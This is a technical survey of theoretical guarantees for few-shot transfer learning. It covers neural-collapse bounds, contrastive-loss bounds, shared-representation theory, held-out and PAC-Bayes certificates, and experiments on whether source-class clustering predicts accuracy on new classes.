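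A correct bound has a factor of $\sqrt p$ where the printed one has $\ln p$ under the root. The correction makes both complexity terms about 46 times as large in the example with 2,048 features. Averaging over disjoint groups of classes would not offset this, because it would reduce the class term only by a factor of about 22. The error does not affect the rates in $\ell$ and $m$ when $p$ is fixed. For realistic amounts of source data, the printed inequality is true regardless of the proof, because its right-hand side exceeds 1.

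### Two meanings of "non-vacuous"

Galanti and colleagues nevertheless say their result is, to their knowledge, the first transfer-learning bound that is non-vacuous in the few-shot setting. They mean that the bound can tend to zero while the number of shots stays fixed. This requires the source CDNV to tend to zero and both $\ell$ and $m$ to grow, with $\gamma$ growing more slowly than $\sqrt\ell$ and $\sqrt m$ up to logarithms.

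The classical bound for a linear classifier trained only on the few examples of the new classes cannot do this, however good the features are. In Theorem 1, the quantities that have to grow are those of the source data. Galanti explains that the new examples are needed only to locate the class centres in a feature space that pretraining has already organised.

The bound can tend to zero if the number of features $p$ stays fixed while the number of source classes $\ell$ grows far beyond it. The class centres can then no longer be equally far apart, but in a space with hundreds of dimensions the smallest distance between them may shrink slowly enough. Under complete collapse, the perfectly symmetric geometry that motivates the theory, $p$ must be at least $\ell-1$ and $\gamma$ grows like $\sqrt\ell$, so the bound does not tend to zero. The claim therefore holds only for some sequences of ever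 larger source datasets.

Other work calls a bound "non-vacuous" if its value on actual data is better than guessing, and Theorem 1 is far from meeting that standard. Dziugaite and Roy used the word in this sense in 2017. Luthra and colleagues do too in their March 2026 paper, where it means a certified error below 50% on two-class tasks. By the same standard, *Weight-Space Learning for Certifiable Few-shot Transfer Learning* calls the bounds of existing learning approaches vacuous when there are few shots.

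Galanti and colleagues concede that their bounds "may be quite loose in practical situations" and offer them as a proof of concept. Galanti also calls the theorem "not a sharp prediction of test accuracy" and considers its value conceptual. The numbers are consistent with this. The theorem identifies quantities that can make few-shot transfer work, but it cannot certify the performance of any existing network.

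### Predicting the error or computing it afterwards

One can evaluate the bound in Theorem 1 from source data alone, before knowing any of the new classes, and a small value would predict the average error on future tasks. Luthra and colleagues instead bound the error on particular new classes, using the variances of those classes. Their bounds therefore require neither a population of classes nor a limit on the network's norms, which is why they can fall below 50% on real features. In their 2025 paper, each "class" can even be a finite training set.

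Even with five shots, a few-shot learner has too few labels to estimate these variances well. In the running example with 64 dimensions, errors in the two estimated centres raise the average squared distance between the centres from 1 to 2.6. Dividing the class variance of 4 by 2.6 gives a CDNV of about 1.5, but the true value is 4. A guarantee based on the shots would need an allowance for such errors, and a larger one for the fourth moments in the 2026 bound.

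Someone with enough labels to estimate the new-class statistics reliably can measure the error directly. The version of mini-ImageNet that Luthra and colleagues used in March 2026 has 500 training images per class. For a task with two new classes, one could build the classifier from five images of each and test it on the other 990. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded random values strays from its mean, the true error is then at most 3.9 percentage points above the measured error, with 95% confidence. A bound computed from new-class statistics is therefore more useful for explaining why the error is small than for replacing a test.

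One can predict the error on unseen classes with useful precision by setting some labelled classes aside before pretraining. The feature map does not depend on these classes, so the resulting bound needs no complexity terms. If they come from the same population as the new classes, the average two-class error over all pairs of them estimates the transfer error. At 95% confidence, the allowance for sampling only some classes is 43 percentage points with the 16 validation classes of mini-ImageNet, 17 points with 100 classes and 5.5 points with 1,000. Theorem 1 needs billions of classes partly because it evaluates the feature map on the classes used to train it.

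## Other ways to guarantee few-shot accuracy

Theorem 1 is meant to predict accuracy on new classes from how tightly the source classes cluster. Other theories use different information, such as the value of a pretraining loss, the number of weights that must be fitted for a new task, or the new task's own labels. Only the theories that use the new task's labels have produced useful guarantees for real networks with few labels.

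### Contrastive pretraining and class collision

Contrastive pretraining is a form of self-supervised training that pulls the feature vectors of two similar inputs together and pushes them away from those of randomly chosen other inputs, called negatives. Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019) asked when a small pretraining loss guarantees accurate classification in *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*.

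They assume that every unlabelled image comes from one of $\ell$ hidden classes, and that two similar images $x$ and $x^+$ are independent draws from the same class, like two different photographs of lions. With one negative $x^-$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{con}}(f)=\mathbb E\,\log_2\!\Big(1+e^{-\langle f(x),\,f(x^+)-f(x^-)\rangle}\Big).$$

The classifier picks the class with the larger $\langle f(x),\mu_c\rangle$, which is the nearest-centre rule if all centres have the same length. Its loss $L_{\text{class}}$ has the same form as the contrastive loss, with the two class centres in place of $f(x^+)$ and $f(x^-)$. A misclassified point has a loss of at least 1, so $L_{\text{class}}$ is an upper bound on the two-class error.

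The proof replaces $f(x^+)$ and $f(x^-)$ by the centres of their classes. Because the loss is convex, this can only lower its average. If the negative comes from another class, the result is the classifier's loss on those two classes. If it comes from the same class, the two centres cancel and the loss is exactly 1. Such a class collision has probability $\tau=1/\ell$ when all classes are equally frequent. Hence $L_{\text{con}}\ge(1-\tau)L_{\text{class}}+\tau$, or

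$$L_{\text{class}}\le\frac{L_{\text{con}}-\tau}{1-\tau}.$$

With 100 classes and a pretraining loss of 0.2, the average two-class error is at most 19%.

Collisions also make a low pretraining loss harder to reach, because they push lions away from other lions. Arora and colleagues show that this part of the loss exceeds 1 by at most a constant times the largest standard deviation of a class in any direction, multiplied by the typical length of a feature vector. The pretraining loss can therefore penalise variance that does not harm the classifier. In one of their examples, each of two classes consists of two points far apart, and the class centres still separate the classes perfectly. But the loss of this map grows with the square of the spread, so it is higher than the loss of 1 for a useless map that sends every input to the origin.

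The result has two gaps for few-shot learning. The new classes must be among the $\ell$ hidden classes of the pretraining data, so lions must already have appeared there without labels. The classifier also uses exact centres, so the result does not depend on the number of shots. Accounting for centres estimated from a few examples would need a separate result, such as the shot bounds of Luthra and colleagues. In practice, centres from five labelled images per class were nearly as accurate. On CIFAR-100, Arora and colleagues measured 92.0% two-class accuracy with centres from all the training images and 90.6% with centres from five per class. For five classes, the figures were 79.4% and 75.7%. However, they used class labels to form the similar pairs, so this pretraining was not truly unlabelled.

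### How many negatives?

Practitioners often use hundreds of negatives per image. With $r$ negatives, the probability of at least one collision is $\tau_r=1-(1-1/\ell)^r$, which is already 97% for ten classes and 32 negatives. A bound that divides by $1-\tau_r$ then becomes very large. *Understanding Negative Samples in Instance Discriminative Self-supervised Representation Learning* (Nozawa and Sato, 2021) pointed out that this contradicts experience, since 511 negatives had given the best results on CIFAR-10.

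They replaced $1-\tau_r$ by the probability $v_{r+1}$ that $r+1$ randomly drawn classes include all $\ell$ classes. This is the coupon collector's problem, and $v_{r+1}$ rises towards 1 as negatives are added. But it is zero when $r+1<\ell$, so the bound is vacuous for few negatives. Ash, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Role of Negatives in Contrastive Representation Learning*, derived a bound for any $r$ that balances coverage of the classes against collisions. This bound is smallest when $r$ is close to $\ell$.

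Bao, Nagano and Nozawa (2021), in *On the Surrogate Gap between Contrastive and Supervised Losses*, put these bounds into a common form for classification among all $\ell$ classes. The table shows the factor by which each bound multiplies the pretraining loss for ten classes.

| Bound | 9 negatives | 32 negatives | 511 negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | 7,100 | 41 | $2\times10^{23}$ |
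| Nozawa and Sato | 5,500 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Ash and colleagues | 31 | 116 | $5\times10^{23}$ |
| Bao and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Bao and colleagues avoid a multiplier by adding a term instead. If feature vectors have length at most $b$ and all classes are equally frequent, then, with natural logarithms in both losses,

$$L_{\text{class}}\le L_{\text{con}}+\ln\frac{\ell}{r}+2\ln\cosh(b^2).$$

The pretraining loss grows roughly like $\ln r$, and the term $\ln(\ell/r)$ offsets this growth. A lower bound of the same form also holds. The gap between the two bounds shrinks as $r$ grows, but only to $4\ln\cosh(b^2)$, which is 1.7 for vectors of length 1.

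That remaining distance is too large for the inequality to guarantee useful accuracy. Each misclassified point has a loss of at least $\ln2\approx0.69$, so the error is at most $L_{\text{class}}/0.69$. Even with the smallest possible pretraining loss, unlimited negatives and the most favourable $b$, this bound is 75% for two classes, where guessing gives an error of 50%, and over 200% for ten classes. The inequality can explain why lowering one loss tends to lower the other, but it cannot prove that any trained network performs better than chance.

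Experiments have not settled the best number of negatives either. Ash and colleagues found that accuracy on a language task rose and then fell as they added negatives, as their bound predicts, but they saw no such pattern on images. Bao and colleagues found that with more negatives, accuracy improved or levelled off on Wikipedia sentences but fell on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, contrary to what one might expect from their bound. They suggest this is partly because the theory concerns the loss, which can improve while accuracy does not.

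### Two copies of the same photograph

Arora, Ash, Bao and their colleagues all treat $x$ and $x^+$ as independent draws from a class. Two crops of the same lion photograph are not independent, since they share a background, a pose and an individual lion. Cui, Wen and Wang (2025), in *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, drop the assumption and add two distances to the bound:

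$$L_{\text{class}}\le\frac{1}{1-\tau_r}\big[L_{\text{con}}-\text{collision term}+A+5B\big].$$

$A$ is the average distance between the feature vectors of an altered copy of one lion photograph and the most similar altered copy of another. $B$ is the largest distance between two altered copies of the same photograph, again on average. Stronger alterations reduce $A$, because tight crops of two different lions may both show only a mane. They also increase $B$, because one crop of a photograph may show the mane and another only grass. Cui and colleagues found that the alteration strengths that best balanced $A$ and $B$ also gave the best classification accuracy.

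The numerical problem remains, because if $B$ is 0.14, then $5B$ alone is about 0.7, which already corresponds to an error bound of 100%. Assuming also that the original image's feature vector is the average over its altered copies reduces the coefficient 5 to 1. The factor $1/(1-\tau_r)$ also appears again, although Cui and colleagues note that one can use the later treatments of negatives instead.

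### When the self-supervised loss approaches a supervised one

Luthra and colleagues took a different approach in 2025 and compared two pretraining losses directly. For each image, the self-supervised loss compares the similarity of two altered copies with a sum of $e^{\text{similarity}}$ over all other images. A supervised variant leaves images of the same class out of that sum. Similarities are cosines between $-1$ and 1, so no term in the sum is more than $e^2$ times another. With $\ell$ equally large classes, there are $\ell-1$ times as many images from other classes as from the same class. Leaving out the same-class images therefore changes the loss by little:

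$$0\le L_{\text{self-supervised}}-L_{\text{supervised}}\le\ln\!\left(1+\frac{e^2}{\ell-1}\right).$$

The right-hand side is 0.60 for ten classes, 0.11 for 64 and 0.007 for 1,000. The result does not assume independence and holds for any network. Luthra and colleagues also prove that a feature map that exactly minimises the supervised loss among all possible maps shows complete neural collapse, which would make few-shot classification easy.

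But the inequality holds for every way of sorting the images into groups of equal size. If we assign the training images to 64 such groups at random, the self-supervised loss is also within 0.11 of the supervised loss for those groups. A feature map cannot collapse onto both the random groups and the real classes, so similar losses do not imply that the features resemble supervised ones. Something else must make the features cluster by classes such as lion and bus, for example the choice of alterations or the network's architecture.

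The inequality also depends on the scale of the similarities. Many methods divide them by a temperature $t$ below 1, which turns $e^2$ into $e^{2/t}$. For 64 classes, the limit rises from 0.11 to 0.62 at $t=0.5$ and to about 16 at $t=0.1$. Luthra and colleagues did measure a gap that shrank in proportion to the number of classes, and found that training without labels brought the supervised loss close to its value under direct training.

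### A shared representation with a linear classifier per task

Another theory assumes that a single feature map suits all tasks and that each task needs only its own linear predictor, or head. In *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2016) studied tasks drawn at random from a population, much as Galanti and colleagues draw classes. Part of the error comes from learning the feature map, and this part shrinks as source tasks are added. Another part comes from fitting the new head.

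Du, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, give a simple formula for linear regression. Suppose there are $\ell$ source tasks with $m$ examples each, the inputs have $D$ coordinates, a linear map reduces them to $p$ features, and the new task has $N$ labels with noise variance $\sigma^2$. Up to constants and logarithms, the squared error exceeds that of the best predictor by at most

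$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{Dp}{\ell m}+\frac pN\right).$$

The term $p/N$ remains even if the feature map is perfect. A least-squares fit projects the $N$ labels onto a $p$-dimensional space of possible predictions. The noise in the labels has expected squared length $N\sigma^2$, and the projection keeps $p\sigma^2$ of it. Averaged over the $N$ examples, this gives an error of $\sigma^2p/N$.

For classification with $p$ features and $N$ labels, the corresponding term is typically of order $\sqrt{p/N}$. With 256 features and 25 labels it is 3.2, and it falls below one half only at about 1,000 labels. With $n$ shots per class, a head for $k$ classes has $kp$ weights and $kn$ labels to fit them, so by this count the term becomes $\sqrt{p/n}$. To bring it below 1, each class needs more shots than there are features, no matter how many classes the task has.

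The dimension matters so much because the theory lets the learner choose any head. Du and colleagues also treat features with many dimensions but heads of limited length, and there the dimension no longer appears directly. A short calculation shows how class separation enters. For two classes with centres $d$ apart, measure the features from the midpoint between the centres. A head of length $2/d$ can output $+1$ at one centre and $-1$ at the other. If the learner considers only heads up to this length, the standard complexity term is

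$$\frac2d\sqrt{\frac{v+d^2/4}{N}}=\sqrt{\frac{4V+1}{N}},$$

where $v$ and $V$ are averages over the two classes. In the running example with 64 dimensions and $V=4$, this is below one half after 68 labels, compared with 256 for $\sqrt{p/N}$. At $V=0.01$, five labels are enough. The requirement for more labels than dimensions is therefore the price of ignoring how the classes cluster.

The source tasks also have to be diverse. Suppose that a good feature map must capture colour, shape and texture, but every source task depends only on colour and shape. A map with a useless texture feature then fits the source tasks perfectly and fails on a new task that needs texture. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, express this with a number $\nu$. For every candidate feature map, the excess error on the worst possible new task must be at most $1/\nu$ times the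 average excess error on the source tasks, apart from a small allowance. If $C_f$ and $C_h$ measure the complexity of the feature maps and the heads, the excess error is of order

$$\frac1\nu\sqrt{\frac{C_f+\ell\,C_h}{\ell m}}+\sqrt{\frac{C_h}{N}} .$$

For linear heads, $C_h$ is about $p$. In linear regression with uncorrelated features of equal variance, $\nu$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $w_iw_i^\top$, where $w_i$ is the head of source task $i$. If the heads have length 1 and are spread evenly over all directions, $\nu$ is $1/p$. If there are fewer source tasks than features, $\nu$ is zero, because there is at least one direction that no source task depends on. Source tasks lack diversity in this sense when a feature map is trained on "dog", "bus" and "guitar" and then used to classify breeds of dog.

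Diversity replaces the random draw of tasks as the basis for the guarantee. The guarantee then holds for every new task that uses the same features, whereas the transfer error is only an average over tasks. The error can also fall with the total number of source examples, $\ell m$, whereas under a random draw the number of source tasks limits the rate. However, $\nu$ depends on the unknown ideal heads, so one cannot compute it directly from the source data.

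In *Unified Structural Factors for Transfer Learning Generalization with PAC-Bayesian Guarantees*, Gao (2026) proposes a related quantity that we can estimate. It is the share of the new task's representation that lies in the subspace spanned by the source task. In tests on six pairs of language tasks, this share and a measure of the new task's complexity together explained over 80% of the variation in transfer error. With so few pairs, two factors could explain much of the variation by chance.

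### Testing on held-out labels

The simplest guarantee comes from setting aside $N$ labelled examples of the new classes and counting the classifier's mistakes on them. If its true error is $e$, it makes no mistakes with probability $(1-e)^N$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper limit

$$e\le1-0.05^{1/N}.$$

If the classifier makes no mistakes, the limit is 45% for $N=5$ and 11% for $N=25$, falling roughly as $3/N$. The binomial distribution also gives the limit when there are mistakes, such as 28% for three mistakes in 25. Calculating the limit does not require the number of features, the number of classes or any knowledge of the source classes. However, the held-out labels cannot be used to train the classifier. With 25 labels for five classes, testing on one image per class leaves four per class for training.

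### PAC-Bayes certificates

PAC-Bayes bounds use the same labels for training and for the guarantee. The user first fixes a probability distribution $P$ over classifiers, the prior, without looking at the new labels. After training, the user chooses another distribution $Q$, the posterior, which favours classifiers that fit the labels. For each test input, the method draws a classifier from $Q$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)$ measures how far training has moved from the prior. Kim, Gouk and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable*, state a common version. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

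$$\text{error}(Q)\le\text{training error}(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)+\ln(N/\delta)}{2(N-1)}} .$$

With 25 labels and $\delta=0.05$, the square root is 0.36 even if the posterior equals the prior, and 0.58 if the divergence between them is 10. If there are no training errors, a tighter version by Seeger gives error limits of 23% and 49% respectively. So the bound can be useful with few labels only if the prior already favours good classifiers for the task.

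Kim and colleagues keep the divergence small by learning very few parameters. They average the weights of several networks that others have already adapted to different tasks, and use the new task's labels only to learn how much each network contributes. With 100 labels, one such method had a test error of 15% on handwritten digits and a certified upper bound of 35%. Their main results cover the five of eight image datasets on which merging worked at all.

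Rezk, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Model Diffusion for Certifiable Few-shot Transfer Learning*, restrict the choice to a finite set of $G$ classifiers. If the prior gives each of them the same probability and the posterior selects one, the divergence is $\ln G$, and the bound becomes

$$\text{error}\le\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(G/\delta)}{2N}} .$$

The set can be large because its size appears only inside a logarithm. It must also contain a good classifier for an unseen task, so Rezk and colleagues use the source classes to build it. They start from CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with a text prompt for each class. For each of 10,000 source tasks, they fit a short prompt of 1,024 numbers. They then train a diffusion model, the kind of generator used to create images, to produce similar prompts, and draw 20,000 of them. For a new task, they pick the generated prompt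 with the lowest error on the labelled images.

With five classes and 16 shots there are 80 labels, and at $\delta=0.05$ the square root is 0.28. Ordinary fine-tuning can choose among far more prompts. Even if each of the 1,024 numbers took only one bit, the corresponding term would be 2.55, or 255%. The generated prompts needed four shots before their typical limit fell below 80%, the error rate of guessing. In the table, "certified" is the median limit over tasks with 16 shots, and the measured errors are averages.

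| Dataset | Generated prompts: certified | Generated prompts: measured | Fine-tuning: measured | Fine-tuning on half the labels: held-out limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 36% | 11.6% | 9.7% | 21% |
| Textures | 42% | 18.5% | 12.1% | 27% |
| Aircraft | 61% | 38.6% | 34.4% | 52% |
| Flowers | 40% | 15.1% | 4.1% | 15% |

The last column is not from the paper. It assumes that a prompt is fine-tuned on eight shots per class and tested on the other 40 images, and that it makes as many mistakes there as its measured eight-shot accuracy implies. On all four datasets, the limit on the error is lower with this split than with the generated prompts. Rezk and colleagues did not try this split, but they compared their method with a held-out limit for CLIP without any training, which was better on birds (30%) and worse on the other three datasets.

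Kim and colleagues reached a different result for merged networks. They used half of the labels to choose a prior and the other half for the posterior and the bound, which usually gave a better certificate than training on one half and testing on the other. PAC-Bayes has an advantage when training on only half the labels lowers accuracy a lot. With CLIP, though, halving the shots from 16 to eight raises the error of fine-tuning by only 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points.

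With more labels, the bound's penalty for choosing from the generated set shrinks. On a second collection of bird photographs, with 128 shots per class, the certified limit was within six points of the measured error, even though the generator had trained on a different bird dataset. Such a shift can make the limit larger, but the limit remains valid because the proof only requires the new task's labelled images to come from the same distribution as its test images. The 2026 version, *Weight-Space Learning for Certifiable Few-shot Transfer Learning*, presents the method as a way to obtain guarantees for uses such as medicine and law.

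The final table compares these guarantees with those based on class separation. In its last two rows, $N$ is the total number of labels across all classes, so adding classes at a fixed number of shots increases $N$.

| Guarantee | What it requires | Effect of shots $n$ | Effect of classes $k$ | Typical value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1 of Galanti and colleagues | source and new classes from one population | CDNV term falls, complexity term rises | factor $k-1$ | vacuous by a factor of thousands |
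| Shot bounds of Luthra and colleagues | variances of the new classes | correction falls like $1/n$ | factor $k-1$ | below 50% for two classes at moderate $n$ |
| Contrastive loss | new classes present in the unlabelled data | none: exact centres | one negative covers two classes; later bounds cover all $\ell$ | at best 75% for two classes in the bound of Bao and colleagues |
| Shared features, free linear head | diverse source tasks | $\sqrt{p/n}$ | cancels, since weights and labels both grow with $k$ | vacuous unless $n$ exceeds $p$ |
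| Held-out test | $N$ labels not used in training | about $3/N$ without mistakes | none at fixed $N$ | 45% for $N=5$, 11% for $N=25$ |
| Finite set of Rezk and colleagues | a set fixed before seeing the labels | $\sqrt{\ln(G/\delta)/(2kn)}$ | more labels at fixed $n$ | 36% to 61% for $N=80$ |

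## Whether separation on source classes predicts accuracy on new ones

Theorem 1's bound is far too loose to predict an error rate, but the source CDNV in its leading term might show which of two feature maps will do better on new classes. This depends on why the maps differ. Researchers have varied the number of source classes, the length of training, the loss function and the layer that supplies the features. In some of these comparisons, the map with the lower source CDNV was more accurate on new classes, and in others it was less accurate.

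### Adding source classes

Galanti and colleagues (2022) ran the experiment closest to the theory. They trained wide residual networks and plain convolutional networks on 5 to 64 randomly chosen source classes from mini-ImageNet, CIFAR-FS, FC-100 and EMNIST, a handwritten-character dataset with only 35 source classes. They then froze the feature map, drew 100 five-class tasks from the new classes, and averaged the results over 20 random initialisations. They classified the new images by ridge regression, so the experiment tests the geometry behind the theory but not the nearest-centre rule.

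With more source classes, the CDNV rose on the source images, since 60 classes are harder to separate than five. It fell on the new classes, and accuracy on them rose. Ranking these networks by source CDNV would therefore have put them in the wrong order. This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, which has other terms that shrink as $\ell$ grows, but it means source CDNVs are comparable only between networks trained on the same number of classes. Each added class also brought its own images, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra classes or the extra images improved the features.

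The CDNV on the new classes mostly levelled off above 1, where the variance bounds give no useful limit on the error. At $V=1$, the best bound on two-class error that $V$ alone allows is $4V/(1+4V)=80\%$, which is above the 50% error from guessing. Yet for spherical Gaussian classes with 256 features and exact centres, the true error at $V=1$ would be $Q(8)$, less than one in a trillion. The results therefore support the claim that a lower CDNV on new classes goes with higher accuracy, but they do not test the bounds.

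The next table gives the accuracy with all source classes for three ways of training the same wide residual network. In the second row, the learning rate drops to a tenth of its value after 30 epochs and again after 60. The third row uses the same schedule but keeps whichever network from the first 60 epochs did best on held-out images of the source classes.

| Training | mini-ImageNet, 1 / 5 shots | CIFAR-FS, 1 / 5 shots | FC-100, 1 / 5 shots |
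|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed learning rate | 58.1% / 72.0% | 68.8% / 81.5% | 45.0% / 57.2% |
| Decaying learning rate | 60.4% / 72.4% | 70.0% / 81.4% | 43.4% / 54.1% |
| Decaying rate, best network kept | 61.3% / 74.7% | 72.4% / 82.9% | 45.8% / 56.9% |

These results were competitive at the time, particularly with one shot. The best five-shot accuracy on mini-ImageNet in the comparison was 82.1%, from a 2020 method that also trained an ordinary classifier first but then fitted a logistic regression to the features.

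### What FC-100 says about the common population

FC-100 breaks the assumption that source and new classes come from one population, because its new classes belong to superclasses that the network was not trained on. The features still transfer, giving 57% accuracy on five classes, almost three times the 20% expected from random guessing. Features can therefore be useful even when this assumption, which the proof needs, does not hold.

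The 26-point gap to CIFAR-FS is harder to interpret. Galanti and colleagues list other methods' results on both benchmarks, and the gap is about as large for all of them. It is 23 points for prototypical networks, which train on simulated few-shot tasks, and 28 points for a method that fine-tunes the whole network on each new task. The gap is therefore not specific to frozen classifiers, but these results do not show how much of it comes from the shift, because no method was trained on a random split and then tested on the FC-100 tasks.

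In the table, letting the learning rate decay, which fits the source classes more closely, left five-shot accuracy almost unchanged on the two benchmarks with random splits but lowered it by three points on FC-100. (The printed uncertainty of the fixed-rate figure, ±10.89, is presumably a misprint for about ±1.1.) Fitting the source classes more closely seems to reduce accuracy more when the new classes are less like them.

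### Training for too long

The same drawback appears within a single training run. With a decaying learning rate and 64 source classes, few-shot accuracy peaked at about iteration 16,000 on CIFAR-FS and 20,000 on mini-ImageNet, soon after the rate first dropped. The CDNV on the new classes was lowest at about the same time, then rose slightly while accuracy fell slightly. Galanti and colleagues attribute both changes to overfitting to the source data and classes.

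This can't be detected from the source training images, because their CDNV generally keeps falling as training continues. Accuracy on held-out images of the source classes is more informative.At five shots, using it to choose the network instead of training to the end gained 2.4 points on mini-ImageNet and 2.7 on FC-100.

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran compared training and test images in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*. They trained several architectures on five image datasets until the training loss was nearly zero. The training images usually collapsed, but the test images of the same classes never collapsed to a negligible variance. They also varied the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 12,500 to 50,000. With more images, the training set collapsed less and the test set collapsed more. Galanti and colleagues found the same effect when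 they added source classes, which made the training problem harder. The source images collapsed less, but the features clustered new data better.

### Training for tighter clusters

In 2020, before the theory existed, Goldblum and colleagues tested whether encouraging features to cluster during training improves few-shot accuracy. According to Galanti and colleagues, Goldblum's group found that tighter clustering correlated with better few-shot performance on several benchmarks. The group then added terms to the training objective that reward clustering, and accuracy improved for both ordinary classifiers and networks trained on simulated few-shot tasks. Their measure of clustering compares the average variance within classes with the average squared distance of the class centres from the overall mean, so it is a global counterpart of the CDNV.

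Munn, Dherin and Gonzalvo (2024), in *The Impact of Geometric Complexity on Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, control clustering indirectly. They measure how strongly the features react to small changes in the input, by the geometric complexity

$$G(f)=\mathbb E\,\lVert\nabla_x f(x)\rVert_F^2 .$$

A map that barely reacts to such changes should give similar images similar features. To make this precise, Munn and colleagues assume a Poincaré inequality, which says that the variance of any smooth function of the input is at most a constant $c$ times its average squared gradient. For $\ell$ equally frequent classes, they conclude that

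$$\text{average CDNV}\;\le\;\frac{c\,G(f)}{\ell-1}\sum_{i\ne j}\frac1{d_{ij}^2},$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the centres of classes $i$ and $j$.

As stated, this bound cannot show that a network collapses. The proposition assumes the Poincaré inequality for the images of all classes together, so $c\,G(f)$ must be at least the total variance of the features, including the variance between the class centres. The right-hand side is therefore at least $(\ell-1)/2$, or 4.5 for ten classes, however tight the clusters are. Complete collapse would contradict the assumption, because the features would be constant within each class, with a gradient of zero, but would still differ between classes. If the inequality is instead assumed for each class separately, the same bound holds with the largest of the classes' constants as $c$, and it can go to zero.

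The value of $c$ is also unknown for real images. Munn and colleagues estimated it at about 1,000 for their CIFAR-10 network by comparing the two sides of the inequality, so the close fit they show between a related error bound and the measured error partly results from how they estimated $c$.

Their experiments do not depend on the bound. They pretrained a ResNet-18 on the source classes of CIFAR-FS with different learning rates, batch sizes and strengths of weight regularisation. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and stronger regularisation all lowered the geometric complexity on the source classes. As it fell, the CDNV on the new classes also fell and five-shot accuracy rose. They report the same pattern for another architecture on mini-ImageNet. These results are evidence that geometric complexity is a useful indicator of few-shot accuracy, but they do not prove that it is the cause,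 because all three settings affect training in many ways.

### New classes that combine source classes

To extend their bound to new classes, Munn and colleagues require the source labels to be finer than the new ones, so that a new class such as "dog" is an equal mixture of source classes such as breeds of dog. They argue that the centres of such mixtures stay a minimum distance apart under neural collapse. A network trained on "dog" that has to tell breeds apart does not meet this requirement.

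That is correct, but the new classes do not collapse. Suppose each new class mixes $r$ source classes, no two new classes share any, and the source classes have collapsed completely onto equally distant centres. If $a$ is the distance between two source centres, the variance of a new class is $a^2(r-1)/(2r)$ and the squared distance between two new centres is $a^2/r$. Hence

$$V=\frac{r-1}{2},\qquad\tilde V=0 .$$

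With ten breeds per class, the CDNV is zero between the source classes but 4.5 between the new classes. The directional CDNV between the new classes is zero because all breeds of a class lie at the same point along the line joining the new centres.

The nearest-centre classifier makes no mistakes here when it uses the exact class centres, but it makes many when it estimates them from a few shots. With one shot per class, a test dog usually belongs to a different breed from the dog in the shot. It is then equally far from both shots, so the classifier does no better than chance. The two-class error is 45% with one shot per class and about 31% with five. Perfect source separation therefore does not guarantee few-shot accuracy, even when the new classes consist entirely of source classes.

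### When more collapse hurts transfer

In 2021, Kornblith and colleagues compared loss functions and reported that those which separated the source classes more produced less transferable features. In 2022, Hui and colleagues gave an extreme case of the problem of distinguishing breeds with features learned for the class "dog". If ten equally common kinds of image collapse onto two points, five kinds on each, no classifier that uses these features can get more than 20% of the images right.

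They tested a milder version of this case. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they pretrained a small network on 1,000 images to tell odd digits from even ones. On CIFAR-10, they pretrained a ResNet-18 on 20,000 images to tell animals from vehicles. They saved each network at several points during pretraining, then fine-tuned each saved version on the ten digits or on eight individual classes. The more the features of the training images had collapsed when a network was saved, the lower its accuracy was after fine-tuning.

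The evidence is weaker for MNIST, because each accuracy was measured on only 100 test images, which gives a standard error of about three points at 90% accuracy. Fine-tuning also changed the whole network, whereas the theory concerns frozen features. Frozen features would probably have done even worse, since Hui and colleagues left out linear probes because their transfer performance was much lower.

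This experiment does not refute any of the bounds, because it meets none of the theory's conditions. Theorem 1 needs very many source classes, and there were only two. The new classes were single digits, which do not come from the same population of classes as "odd" and "even". Each new class also needs to form its own cluster, but the training objective pushed the classes together. If these unmet conditions fully explain the result, more collapse should stop reducing accuracy on new classes once there are many source classes.

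Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse* by pretraining ResNet-50 networks on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and measuring transfer to CIFAR-10. They varied the collapse by changing the amount of data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of the images, or the strength of adversarial training, which trains on images altered to mislead the network. Networks with less collapse on the source images transferred better, but only up to a point.

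Beyond that point, accuracy fell again. In one set of experiments the turning point was at a ratio of within-class to between-class variation of about 1, but in another accuracy kept rising past 2. Li and colleagues found no general way to locate the turning point. They explain the fall with the example of an untrained network, whose features are very diverse but do not separate any classes. Source collapse is therefore not a reliable guide to accuracy on new classes, even with many source classes, and the reply to Hui and colleagues only partly succeeds.

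### Reducing collapse on purpose

The networks in these comparisons differ in more than their collapse. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of collapse. It first compares the layers of one network, a VGG-17 pretrained on 100 ImageNet classes, on four other datasets. Layers with more collapse were better at detecting images from outside the source classes (correlation 0.77), but their features were worse for classifying the new datasets (correlation −0.60). Later layers are also more specialised in other ways, so these correlations alone do not show that collapse causes the differences.

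Harun and colleagues then changed the collapse directly. If every class shrinks towards a point, the entropy of the features, which measures how spread out their distribution is, goes to minus infinity. A training term that rewards entropy therefore prevents complete collapse. They estimate the entropy from the distance between each feature vector and its nearest neighbour in the batch. After scaling the vectors to length 1, they add

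$$-\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N}\log\min_{t\ne s}\lVert z_s-z_t\rVert$$

to the loss, where $N$ is the batch size and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the term. It applies only to the encoder, the part of the network that supplies features for new tasks. A further block of layers between the encoder and the classifier has fixed weights that encourage collapse, so the network can still separate its source classes sharply. The encoder transferred better with less collapse, and the additional block was better at detecting unfamiliar images.

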